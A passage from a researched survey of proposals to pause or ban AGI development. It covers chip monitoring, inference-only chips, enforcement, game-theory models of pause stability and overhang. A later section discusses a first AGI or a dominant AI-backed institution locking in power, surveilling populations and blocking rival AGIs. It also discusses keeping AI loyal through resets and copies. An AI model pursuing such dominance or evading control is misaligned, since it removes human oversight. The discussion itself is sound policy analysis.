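Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is a unit of chip capacity equal to one H100. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their top speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second each, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so 40% of that is more realistic:

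16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

At this rate, the 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, and about five years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. The limit therefore lets small groups experiment but makes it very slow for any one of them to train a large model, at least until better algorithms reduce the compute required.

It would still affect many people who have no interest in superintelligence. A university department with three servers would exceed the limit and have to give one up, move the equipment to a monitored site or accept inspectors. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one would require owners to gather their chips in monitored facilities.

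Gathering the chips at secure sites would make supervision more reliable. Inspectors could stay on the premises, cameras could record who touched the machines, and an operator could cut the power to every chip from one place. Governments already know how to inspect buildings, and Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to inspecting data centres. Moving the chips and building enough secure sites would take more work than the inspections. Companies would also worry about inspectors learning their secrets, a risk Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

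### Telling ordinary use from training

Most proposals would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish using a model from training a new one. This is difficult because the two involve many of the same calculations. When a model answers a question (inference), chips pass the question through the model's weights. During training, chips also pass data through the weights, but they then work backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and they share the results with one another.

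Inspectors could check for these differences by measuring a data centre's power use and network traffic from outside the machines. They could also ask the operator to declare what the chips had been doing, then rerun a sample of the work to see whether the results matched. Koopmanschap and Barten think a combination of such checks would be enough, partly because inspectors could always turn the machines off if they had doubts.

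That is a reasonable argument for preventing training, but it barely addresses how much ordinary use could continue. Inspectors can already verify that a data centre is off, but it is much harder to verify that a busy one is only answering customers' questions. Fithian says the tools for this will probably take some time to become reliable. If they weren't ready when a ban began, governments would have to shut down useful services or accept a weaker guarantee that no training was taking place.

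Limiting the speed of the connections between chips might reduce the need for inspectors, since large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. Chips with such built-in limits do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a warning that these limits may become less useful as researchers learn to train models over slower connections.

A government could instead adopt a rule that is easier to check. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to make American companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. Companies could not then disguise forbidden training as permitted training, because no training would be permitted. The forecasting group sees this as a temporary measure until better rules are ready, because it would also stop useful training.

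Even perfect checks on training would not stop developers from giving existing models more computing power for each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as the main source of new capability in the most advanced AI systems. To limit it too, an enforcer would have to monitor how people use AI.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would build the restriction into chips. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models quickly but lack some of the operations needed for efficient training. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the paper, says that even a large number of these chips would be little use for training a successor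 to today's models. The same limit would apply to an AI system trying to train its own successor.

Designers could go further and build an approved model's structure and weights permanently into the chip. Model-specific chips already exist, but they have sold poorly because new models soon make them out of date. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (published in English by Mint), Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause would make these chips more attractive, because a company could expect to use the same chip for longer if nobody was going to release a better model the next year. Scientists could still use training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" if they declared their work and did it openly.

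The new chips would take time to produce. Until then, governments would have to find and register most of the old ones and check that nobody was using them for frontier training. The hardwired pause would therefore face the same problems at first as Scher and colleagues' agreement. It should become easier to enforce as old chips wear out or go out of service and are replaced by ones that can't do the forbidden work.

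According to the Berkeley paper, such a pause could last a decade or more, but this depends heavily on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given model kept falling threefold each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years, and a few hundred leftover chips would be far easier to miss. Efficiency might improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers would have fewer training-capable chips for their experiments, but the plan as described doesn't rely on a ban on research.

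The estimate of a decade also depends on a good enough count of existing chips, strict monitoring of factories, and continued cooperation between the United States and China. It covers only a case in which both countries want to pause as long as each can confirm that the other is pausing too. It therefore describes what might be possible once the main political problem has been solved, and Holliday himself says that political willingness may be the hardest part. Fithian thinks that others could slow down a superpower that refused, but that imposing a pause on one would be much harder than getting its agreement.

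### Restricting research

Research restrictions are meant to keep a compute limit effective for longer, because one good idea can greatly reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. That equaled roughly two years of ordinary progress, and the next such idea could arrive with little warning.

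Several governments already restrict work on nuclear and chemical weapons, so they have some experience with this kind of enforcement. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement, states would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence to detect forbidden work. Inspectors would also check the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research.

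There are so few specialists that a well-known researcher who suddenly stops publishing and moves to an unnamed employer may attract attention. But theoretical work is hard to detect because researchers can do it with pen and paper, without a factory or noticeable electricity use. Testing ideas at scale requires chips, so research controls would probably work best alongside chip controls.

Barnett and colleagues rate defining the forbidden research as a problem that still needs significant effort, and much of the research that makes AI cheaper to run also makes it cheaper to train. The number of possible researchers may also grow once AI systems can do this work themselves. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the instructions governing a model's behaviour should forbid it from doing algorithmic research. That might work for a model offered through a company's own service, but the company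 could not control a model whose weights were already public.

These measures have less support than chip controls. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would protect whistleblowers. Only two would monitor where researchers work, and Scher is the lead author of both.

### Acting against violators

Detecting violations is useful only if they have consequences, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify any. Scher and colleagues propose escalating steps, starting with the chip embargo on states outside their agreement. A state that still pursued superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could take direct action to disrupt the project. A process for settling disputes is meant to prevent them from doing so unnecessarily.

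Export controls and sanctions could do a lot against a small country that buys all its chips abroad, but they are much weaker against the United States or China. Each is too important to the world economy for others to isolate easily, and if one breaks the agreement, the most obvious response is for the other to start training again. That threat may be enough to deter cheating. Eichengreen and colleagues describe the two countries as players in a repeated game, in which a country that cheats for a short-term gain could lose more in the long run if the agreement collapsed. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), cooperation can hold as long as each country's benefit from it at least covers the cost of enough monitoring to discourage cheating.

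Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence that would not need an agreement. Under their plan, which Barnett and colleagues summarise, each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to a destabilising capability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, echoing the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would also restrict chip exports and protect model weights and algorithmic secrets from theft, to keep such capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors.

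Deterring rivals with the threat of attack is attractive because a state could start alone, without inspectors or trust. But it would have to know what its rival was building and decide how close to AGI was too close, and the rival might well disagree. An attack could start a war if it was mistaken, or if it was justified but the target considered it unprovoked. Deterrence also wouldn't stop all development. Both countries could keep improving their models up to the point where they expected an attack, and nobody has agreed on where that is.

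Sabotage, like satellite surveillance, doesn't work against hidden projects, because a state cannot attack a project it hasn't found. Scher and colleagues admit that world leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the agreement so that they can try to build superintelligence first. Even some supporters of restraint doubt that international enforcement would work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international enforcement, but "still fairly pessimistic" about both.

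### Surveillance and monopoly

Many critics worry more about the consequences of successful enforcement than about its failure. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. A body that could find every AI chip, inspect every data centre and follow leading scientists would have unusual power. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the governments of the United States and China would hold most of that power and could use the same tools against political opponents.

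Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but think the alternative is worse. They expect that, without an agreement, a private company will build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its developers managed to make it obedient, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts some research. Narrow legal powers, shared international control and openness about how inspectors work could limit the additional danger.

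This reply is most persuasive to readers who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Anyone who doubts that would have to accept a definite increase in state power to prevent something that may not happen. The proposed safeguards would also be hardest to maintain in a country without independent courts or a free press. Barnett and colleagues make a more practical argument for acting early, which is that controlling dangerous AI once people are using it would require much more invasive measures.

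How intrusive enforcement must be depends largely on the size of the computer systems it has to cover. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that states could monitor all the relevant facilities with minimal impact on consumer hardware. This is plausible as long as dangerous training requires thousands of expensive chips, but not if a few gaming computers would be enough. To avoid having to monitor everyone later, Scher and colleagues would prefer to monitor some scientists now.

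A ban could also make today's leading AI companies more powerful. If nobody may train a new frontier model, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would no longer have to worry about a newcomer building a better one. The hardwired pause could strengthen them further, because the new chips might run only approved models. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position.

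The article doesn't set out the rules, but governments have long regulated the prices of electricity and water companies for a similar reason. Regulators could also approve models with public weights, which any company could offer to customers. This would preserve some competition, although the public models might be less capable than the best private ones. If the leading companies helped to decide which models were safe enough to run, they would have a reason to exclude their rivals' models.

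## Models of when a ban holds and when it breaks down

An agreement between the United States and China would last only while both governments preferred keeping it to breaking it. Governments have not yet tried to freeze AI development together, so researchers have built mathematical models of how they might behave. Researchers have also used related models to study whether a halt would make AI safer or only delay it. All of these models rely on assumed numbers, and some of the conclusions change when those numbers change.

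### The race as a game

In the simplest model, two governments each choose whether to pause or advance. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the payoffs below in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Each number is one country's payoff, and the rival's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

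To get these numbers, he multiplies the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by the value of what the country would then have, and subtracts the country's costs. Survival is worth 1, and sole control of the most powerful AI is worth another 4, which the countries share equally if neither gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. When both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

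Each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the rival advances, it yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. So both advance and get 1.0, although both would have preferred the 2.5 they would get if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Scher and colleagues see the same dilemma among AI companies and point out that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would go ahead without him.

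Inspections can change the outcome if they have a high enough chance, q, of exposing a secret project early enough for the rival to restart its own. A cheater who is exposed in time gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, so cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. That is less than the 2.5 from complying once q is above about 32%, so inspections can deter cheating even if they miss many violations. The punishment, a return to the race, is credible because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. A harsher response, such as sabotage, would deter cheating at an even lower chance of detection.

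But with a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheats still has a 68% chance of going undetected. That risk would deter only a government that weighed the odds in this way and did not overestimate its ability to hide. Inspections also don't make the countries trust each other at the start. If each expects the other to race, racing is still the best choice for both.

For a ban to hold, governments must also believe that the race is dangerous. If they thought the chance of catastrophe was 10% whatever anyone did, the gain from pausing together would fall from 1.5 to 0.6, just the saving in development costs. The chance of detection needed to sustain the pause would rise from 32% to 67%. Less worried governments might therefore need much better inspections to keep the same agreement in place.

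### When some countries keep going

If only some countries stop, the others have time to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect a halt by the United States alone to cause a delay of six months, which is close to common estimates of how far China is behind. However, a country that is six months behind may need more or less than six months to catch up.

A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. When the leader stops, it produces nothing new to copy, and the follower slows down as it gets closer. Let u be the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own progress at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace, and its own research continues at a constant speed, its catch-up time is its lag multiplied by

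(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

With no copying, a six-month lag takes six months to close. If about 80% of the follower's progress comes from copying, u is 3.9 and the same lag takes 12 months to close.

The 12-month figure is an assumption. The AI Futures Project judged that a rival would need about a year to catch up, and Gan calculated how much copying would make that true. If the rival had as much compute as the leader and copied nothing, it would catch up in only 4.4 months, because its research would be faster than the leader's had been six months earlier. Scher and colleagues' figure of six months falls between these two.

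The same argument applies to countries outside an agreement between the United States and China. They could still study published research and models with public weights, but the projects they now learn from would no longer be advancing. Their recent progress is therefore a poor guide to how fast they would continue alone.

Opponents of restraint say that it would hand the lead to China. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post, discusses the fear of lasting authoritarian control if China gets superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues concede that even their joint agreement would give up America's technological lead. Gan's example supports the objection for a long one-sided halt, because the follower overtakes after 12 months, but it gives less support to the claim that any restraint loses the lead. In the example, a leader that normally spends half its compute on improving its models could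 cut that share to about 0.9% and still stay ahead, though eventually by almost nothing. If it cut the share to 0.5%, the follower would overtake after about 20 months.

Even a country that stays ahead can increase the total danger by slowing down at the wrong time. In one of Gan's simulations, a legal limit on monthly risk cuts the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But with a rival racing, the chance that either country causes one rises from 80% to 97%, because the limit slows the leader when its models are most dangerous and gives the follower time to reach the same stage.

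A government can also try to lengthen its lead. In the same example, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. Protecting algorithmic secrets would therefore delay the follower more than slowing its supply of chips, but only because Gan attributes most of the follower's progress to copying.

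### Why an honest pause becomes harder to keep

Breakout time is how long a country needs to reach a forbidden capability once it cheats on an agreement or leaves it. The other country has to discover the project and respond within that time. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how breakout time can shrink even if nobody cheats.

The example starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering. It ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. At the start, two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to pause for 36 months. They stop improving their models but continue safety research, and their compute keeps doubling every six months. Quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so their potential research speed doubles every year.

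The gap between the leader's and the follower's models stays the same during the pause, but a secret project that starts later has more compute. If the follower started one when the pause began, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen model. If it complied for a year first, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

The arithmetic is easier to see without copying. Take a secret project that would need 12 months if it started on the first day of the pause. If it starts d months later, it needs

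12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months.

This gives 7.0 months for a project that starts after one year and 3.9 for one that starts after two.

A shorter breakout time requires more intensive inspection. If inspectors find a secret project at a rate of m per month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach the 32% needed for deterrence, m × w must be at least 0.383. But neither country will accept monitoring that costs more than it gains from cooperation, which is 1.5 in this example. Gan sets the cost at 27m, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Deterrence therefore works only if inspectors have at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89, months to find the project.

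He calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring needed would cost more than the agreement was worth to either country. Holding a cheater's chance of success to 10% instead of 68% would take about six times as much monitoring from the first day and cost more than three times what either country would pay.

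When the two countries are equally advanced, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. Whether an agreement holds, and for how long, then depends on how long it takes to build a decisive lead. In Gan's example, no agreement holds if it takes six months, because that is shorter than the critical window. If it takes 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
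|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Responding to a discovery takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but copies nothing | Never holds |
| A full-speed race has a 75% chance of catastrophe for the leader alone | 10.4, and only from month 6.1 |
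| The same chance is 25% | 0.1 |

The last two rows use risks from Gan's simulations in place of those assumed in the payoffs, and they show that either raising or lowering the danger of a race can weaken an agreement. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months. If a race is much less dangerous, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain too little from cooperation to justify the inspections.

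Gan gives no separate result for a five-year pause, such as the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. He says the outcome depends on the cost of monitoring, the speed of response and the safety terms. But in a version of his model with slower AI progress and a six-year pause, cooperation ends at month 19.1, or at month 27.8 if the countries do the same safety research and verify it. On those assumptions, countries would stop cooperating before a five-year pause was half over.

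A ban with no end date has another weakness, because the incentive to cheat never falls as it does near the end of a fixed pause. By then, a cheater has too little time to catch up before everyone restarts. Governments could write a permanent ban as a series of short, renewable pauses, but every renewal would give them a chance to leave.

The result depends on compute growing throughout the pause. If governments stopped the production of AI chips, breakout time would shrink only through better algorithms or improvements to existing chips. Gan also assumes the cheater can run its normal research programme in secret. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, a secret project would have to use whatever chips inspectors had missed, which should make it slower. On the other hand, Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring. Governments would also worry that inspectors might learn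 military secrets, and could therefore reject an agreement that looks affordable in his example.

It is also unclear what a follower would gain by cheating successfully. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of AI first, at month 39.6, even if it does nothing until the pause ends. No breakout in this example lets the follower finish first, so cheating is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it against the leader before the race ends.

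### When waiting makes AI safer

An agreement could hold perfectly without making AI much safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies how the timing of a pause affects the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI. His "hazard" is the monthly rate of that catastrophe, as opposed to the yearly chance that someone creates AGI. He writes it as

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

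F is the capability of the best model. State hazard, h(F), is the monthly risk from having that model in use. The longer people run it, the more opportunities it has to do harm. Step hazard, k(F), is the risk per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of risk.

If developers learn nothing from safety research, going more slowly makes catastrophe more likely, because they take the same risky steps but spend more time with each dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

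An early pause can reduce the risk of catastrophe even if developers learn nothing about safety during it. Suppose they stop for 12 months at the beginning of the same 18-month period. The first model is fairly safe, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so the pause adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.0282 to the total hazard. Developers' compute quadruples during the pause, so when they resume, they pass through the later and much more dangerous models faster, which removes 0.201 from the total. The net effect is a fall of 0.173, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%.

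Starting a pause later prevents about as much risk but adds more, because a more dangerous model stays in use during the pause. The two effects cancel out for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and a later pause raises the overall risk. Most of the danger is still ahead at that point, because Gan places three-quarters of it in the last three months of full-speed development.

The result depends on his assumption that step hazard, the monthly risk from training new models, is proportional to the speed of development. Doubling the speed then doubles the monthly risk but halves the time training takes, so the total risk from training stays the same. If moving faster made each step more dangerous, faster development after the pause could cancel the pause's benefit.

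Useful safety research makes a much bigger difference. At the productivity Gan assumes for safety research, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, provided that developers move their research compute into safety, then resume at the original pace and reach every later level exactly a year late. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces this kind of risk, and Gan treats that as the central unknown.

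### Whether a pause only postpones a faster jump

Overhang is unused compute or ideas that build up during a pause and allow rapid catch-up afterwards. Critics argue that a pause therefore only postpones a faster and more dangerous jump. Testing this claim requires knowing how much faster development would be after a pause and whether the extra speed would add risk.

In Gan's equations, developers who pause for 12 months at the start and then return to full research finish only about five months late. After a 36-month pause, they cover the whole 18-month path in 3.6 months. After a five-year pause, they would cover it in about one month if compute kept doubling throughout. That is an extreme case, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models. Still, a long ban on training with no limit on chips could be followed by very rapid progress. Gan cites a similar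 warning from the AI Futures Project about compute left unused under an international agreement.

The effect on risk depends on how danger rises with the speed of development. If the monthly risk rises with the square of the speed, developers who go twice as fast face four times the monthly risk for half as long, so their total risk doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) analyse the same question for technology in general in *Existential Risk and Growth* (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). They conclude that bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves the cumulative risk unchanged if danger is proportional to the rate of experiments, but raises it if danger grows more than proportionally.

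Gan's proportional assumption is more plausible for a short pause than for a long one. A 12-month pause at the start makes development about twice as fast when it resumes and about a third faster at the end, so testers would still have months to study the models. They could hardly do the same work if all the development took one month. Overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a long ban without chip controls than to a short early pause. Limiting chip production would reduce the eventual jump and lengthen breakout time, because growing compute causes both problems.

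Trammell and Aschenbrenner object more broadly that stopping is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist. In an earlier version (2024), they give two reasons why faster progress can lower long-run risk. Society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and people are willing to give up more for safety as they become richer. The growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

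This objection doesn't settle whether to ban AGI. The 2024 result concerns faster progress in every sector, whereas an AGI ban would stop one technology and let work on vaccines or computer security continue. The quoted passage also says that permanent stagnation can lower risk by avoiding the most dangerous experiments altogether. The objection is strongest against a temporary ban during which nobody learns how to make AI safer, because the same experiments would happen later and existing dangers would continue in the meantime.

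Those existing dangers may be small compared with the risk from AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower AI risk by about 1% and raise the risk of extinction from natural causes by 0.0001%. It uses an estimate of one existential catastrophe from nuclear war per thousand centuries. On these figures delay is clearly worthwhile, but the comparison assumes that an extra year would reduce AI risk by that much.

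In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supports less delay because he considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people have 40 years left on average and superintelligence could extend this to 1,400, launching it increases their life expectancy as long as (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40. By this measure, they should accept any chance of annihilation below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be one-third.

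In Bostrom's model, waiting can still be the best choice. A short delay is enough if safety improves very quickly, and waiting mostly leads to more deaths if it barely improves. The longest delays are best when safety improves fairly slowly but enough to be worth waiting for, and they usually last less than ten years. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing, it is best never to launch, so even from his point of view a permanent ban is sometimes right.

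In *full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. They disagree partly about whose interests count. Bostrom leaves out future generations, though he acknowledges that earlier work, including his own, showed that very long delays could be justified for their sake. In a note introducing the paper, he adds that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider important factors that it omits.

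Bostrom would also pause later than the drafted bans, which would stop development before AGI exists. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait briefly before fully deploying it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In Gan's main scenario, stopping early is better because lessons from weak models keep protecting people from stronger ones. But if half of that knowledge loses its value as models get stronger, and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time to start the pause moves from the first day to month 9.2. The final chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. So the best time to stop depends on how well safety research on today's models would carry over to AGI.

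Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and according to Gan, he lists a compute overhang as one way this could happen. An overhang alone does not make a pause pointless, because developers would also return with whatever they had learned about safety, and regulators could make them resume slowly. But if the pause ended because a country had cheated, its rivals would probably use all their accumulated compute at once.

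### Conditions and sizes

These models are most useful for showing what would strengthen or weaken an agreement. For example, an agreement is harder to sustain when a potential cheater has more compute. That relationship doesn't depend on the exact payoffs, although Gan's deadline of 18.9 months does.

His estimates of danger are even less certain. A joint 24-month pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish development also ends the danger from the other's AI. The chance is 79% if the second country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes too. Both Gan papers also take their main inputs from the AI Futures Project, including the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and the year a rival would need to catch up, so their agreement on those points is not independent evidence.

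Researchers can replace some of these assumptions with measurements, such as how fast compute is growing and how much of it a country could hide. They have no comparable way to measure what a government would risk for control of superintelligence, and in Gan's game that value helps determine whether an agreement can start.

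## Whether the first AGI could be used to prevent later ones

The bans described so far depend on governments agreeing to them, or at least deterring one another. The first AGI or its owner might instead be powerful enough to block all later AGIs without anyone's agreement. Nobody has built such a system, so the only evidence is arguments and comparisons with past governments.

### A single power at the top

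*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom imagines a machine that people would barely notice because it enforced only a few background rules. One of those rules could be that nobody else may build AGI.

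He thinks an agency with a decisive lead in AI could form a singleton by using its technology to stop others from catching up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that supporters of this view expect. Once AI systems can do AI research, the leader improves faster than anyone else and its lead grows. It then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that rivals cannot match. Finally, it stops all other AI programmes by threat or by force. Some supporters hope instead that a coalition of democracies will get far ahead and persuade other countries to accept a ban on the spread of AGI.

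Either way, the winner would have no obvious reason to stop its own research. The number of AGI developers could fall to one while AI improved as fast as before, or faster.

The "AI Nanny" proposal would also limit the first AGI itself. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing things that most people would oppose if they knew in advance. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel hopes that people would know by then how to create a much more powerful AI safely.

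Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposes this because he doesn't believe governments can prevent later AGIs. He thinks regulators are too slow, and that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity. He calls the Nanny "odious" but thinks the alternatives are worse.

### How a regime could last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that such a regime could last. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument has three steps.

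Computers can keep a stored goal from changing by holding several copies of the data and going with the majority. If each copy of a binary digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping the copies in different places protects them from fires and earthquakes. An institution could also store a whole artificial mind that understood the goal and could apply it to new cases. Under a ban on AGI, such a mind might help decide whether an unfamiliar kind of program is covered, a problem that treaty drafters have not solved.

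The institution then needs AI systems that carry out the goal and stay loyal to it. This is harder, because a system that works in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often to a version that has passed thorough tests. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies with the original values, explain the situation to each in a different way and compare their answers. It could also forbid lines of thought that kept causing trouble or, in the extreme case, halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

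The last step is to prevent anyone from overthrowing the institution. Loyal AI systems would do all the essential work, from commanding the army to producing energy, so a strike or mutiny could not bring it down. The institution would watch the population closely enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. It might also have to ban any AI more capable than its own, because its watchers might not understand what such a system was doing. A dominant institution could therefore ban new AGI to protect itself, even if its founders had never worried about AI safety.

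Watching everyone closely would have been far too expensive in 2022. By Finnveden and colleagues' figures, it cost about $10 an hour that year to rent eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably do at least as much computation as a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching 8 billion people about $700 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After ten years at those rates, the annual cost would be between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to make computation cheaper still and the world much richer, and they doubt that such complete surveillance would be necessary.

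They also explain why the instability of past governments may be a poor guide.

| Past cause of instability | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | No comparable outside power exists |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of communist states | AI systems don't age, and copies survive accidents |
| New technology that favours new values | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | The institution is too far ahead for an invention to overturn it, or there is nothing major left to invent |
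| Coups and revolts | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and officials and can defeat everyone else |

The historical evidence on how much ageing limits dictators' rule is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so most evidently lose power for other reasons. The argument therefore depends mainly on removing foreign enemies and disloyal supporters, which requires overwhelming power and reliably obedient AI.

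Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that people would want to build one or could do so as soon as AGI appeared. They are confident about storing goals and defending against attacks, but less sure about making AI loyal and keeping it that way. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate. A ban on new AGI would matter even if it lasted only a century, so doubts about longer periods hardly affect the question here.

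The bigger gap in "AGI and Lock-in" is that it doesn't show that a single company or country could become dominant by building AGI first. It assumes a dominant institution and examines whether that institution could last, and it suggests that most of the world's economic and military powers might set it up together.

### How big a lead would be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first AGI could be used to prevent later ones, because the leading country's closest rival would probably have AI that was only slightly worse. They accept that a country with very advanced AI might be able to dominate one with today's AI. But if AI improves through many small steps, a leader at level 30 may have little power over a rival at level 29, even if its advantage would be decisive against one at level 15.

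A rival's disadvantage depends on the speed of progress as well as the length of its delay. Suppose the rival trails by six months. If the leader's research output doubles every year, the rival's output is 71% of the leader's. If AI speeds up research until output doubles every month, the same delay leaves the rival with less than 2%. The dominance argument therefore holds only if there is a period of extremely fast progress during which the rival cannot copy the leader's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the speed as an open question. More chips and data may bring diminishing returns, but better algorithms could lead to still better ones.

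They are more doubtful that the leader could keep rivals from copying its work. They put AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the highest level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. A state that stole the model's weights could catch up almost at once if it had the chips and skills to use them. Rivals can also train their own models on a leading model's answers.

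The leader would then have to turn better AI into military power. That could take years if it depended on building many drones and other weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Stopping AGI projects might take less force than conquest, since disabling data centres and chip factories could be enough. But a nuclear-armed country might retaliate, so the leader would need either a defence against nuclear weapons or a way to stop the projects without starting a war.

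### Whether the AGI would obey

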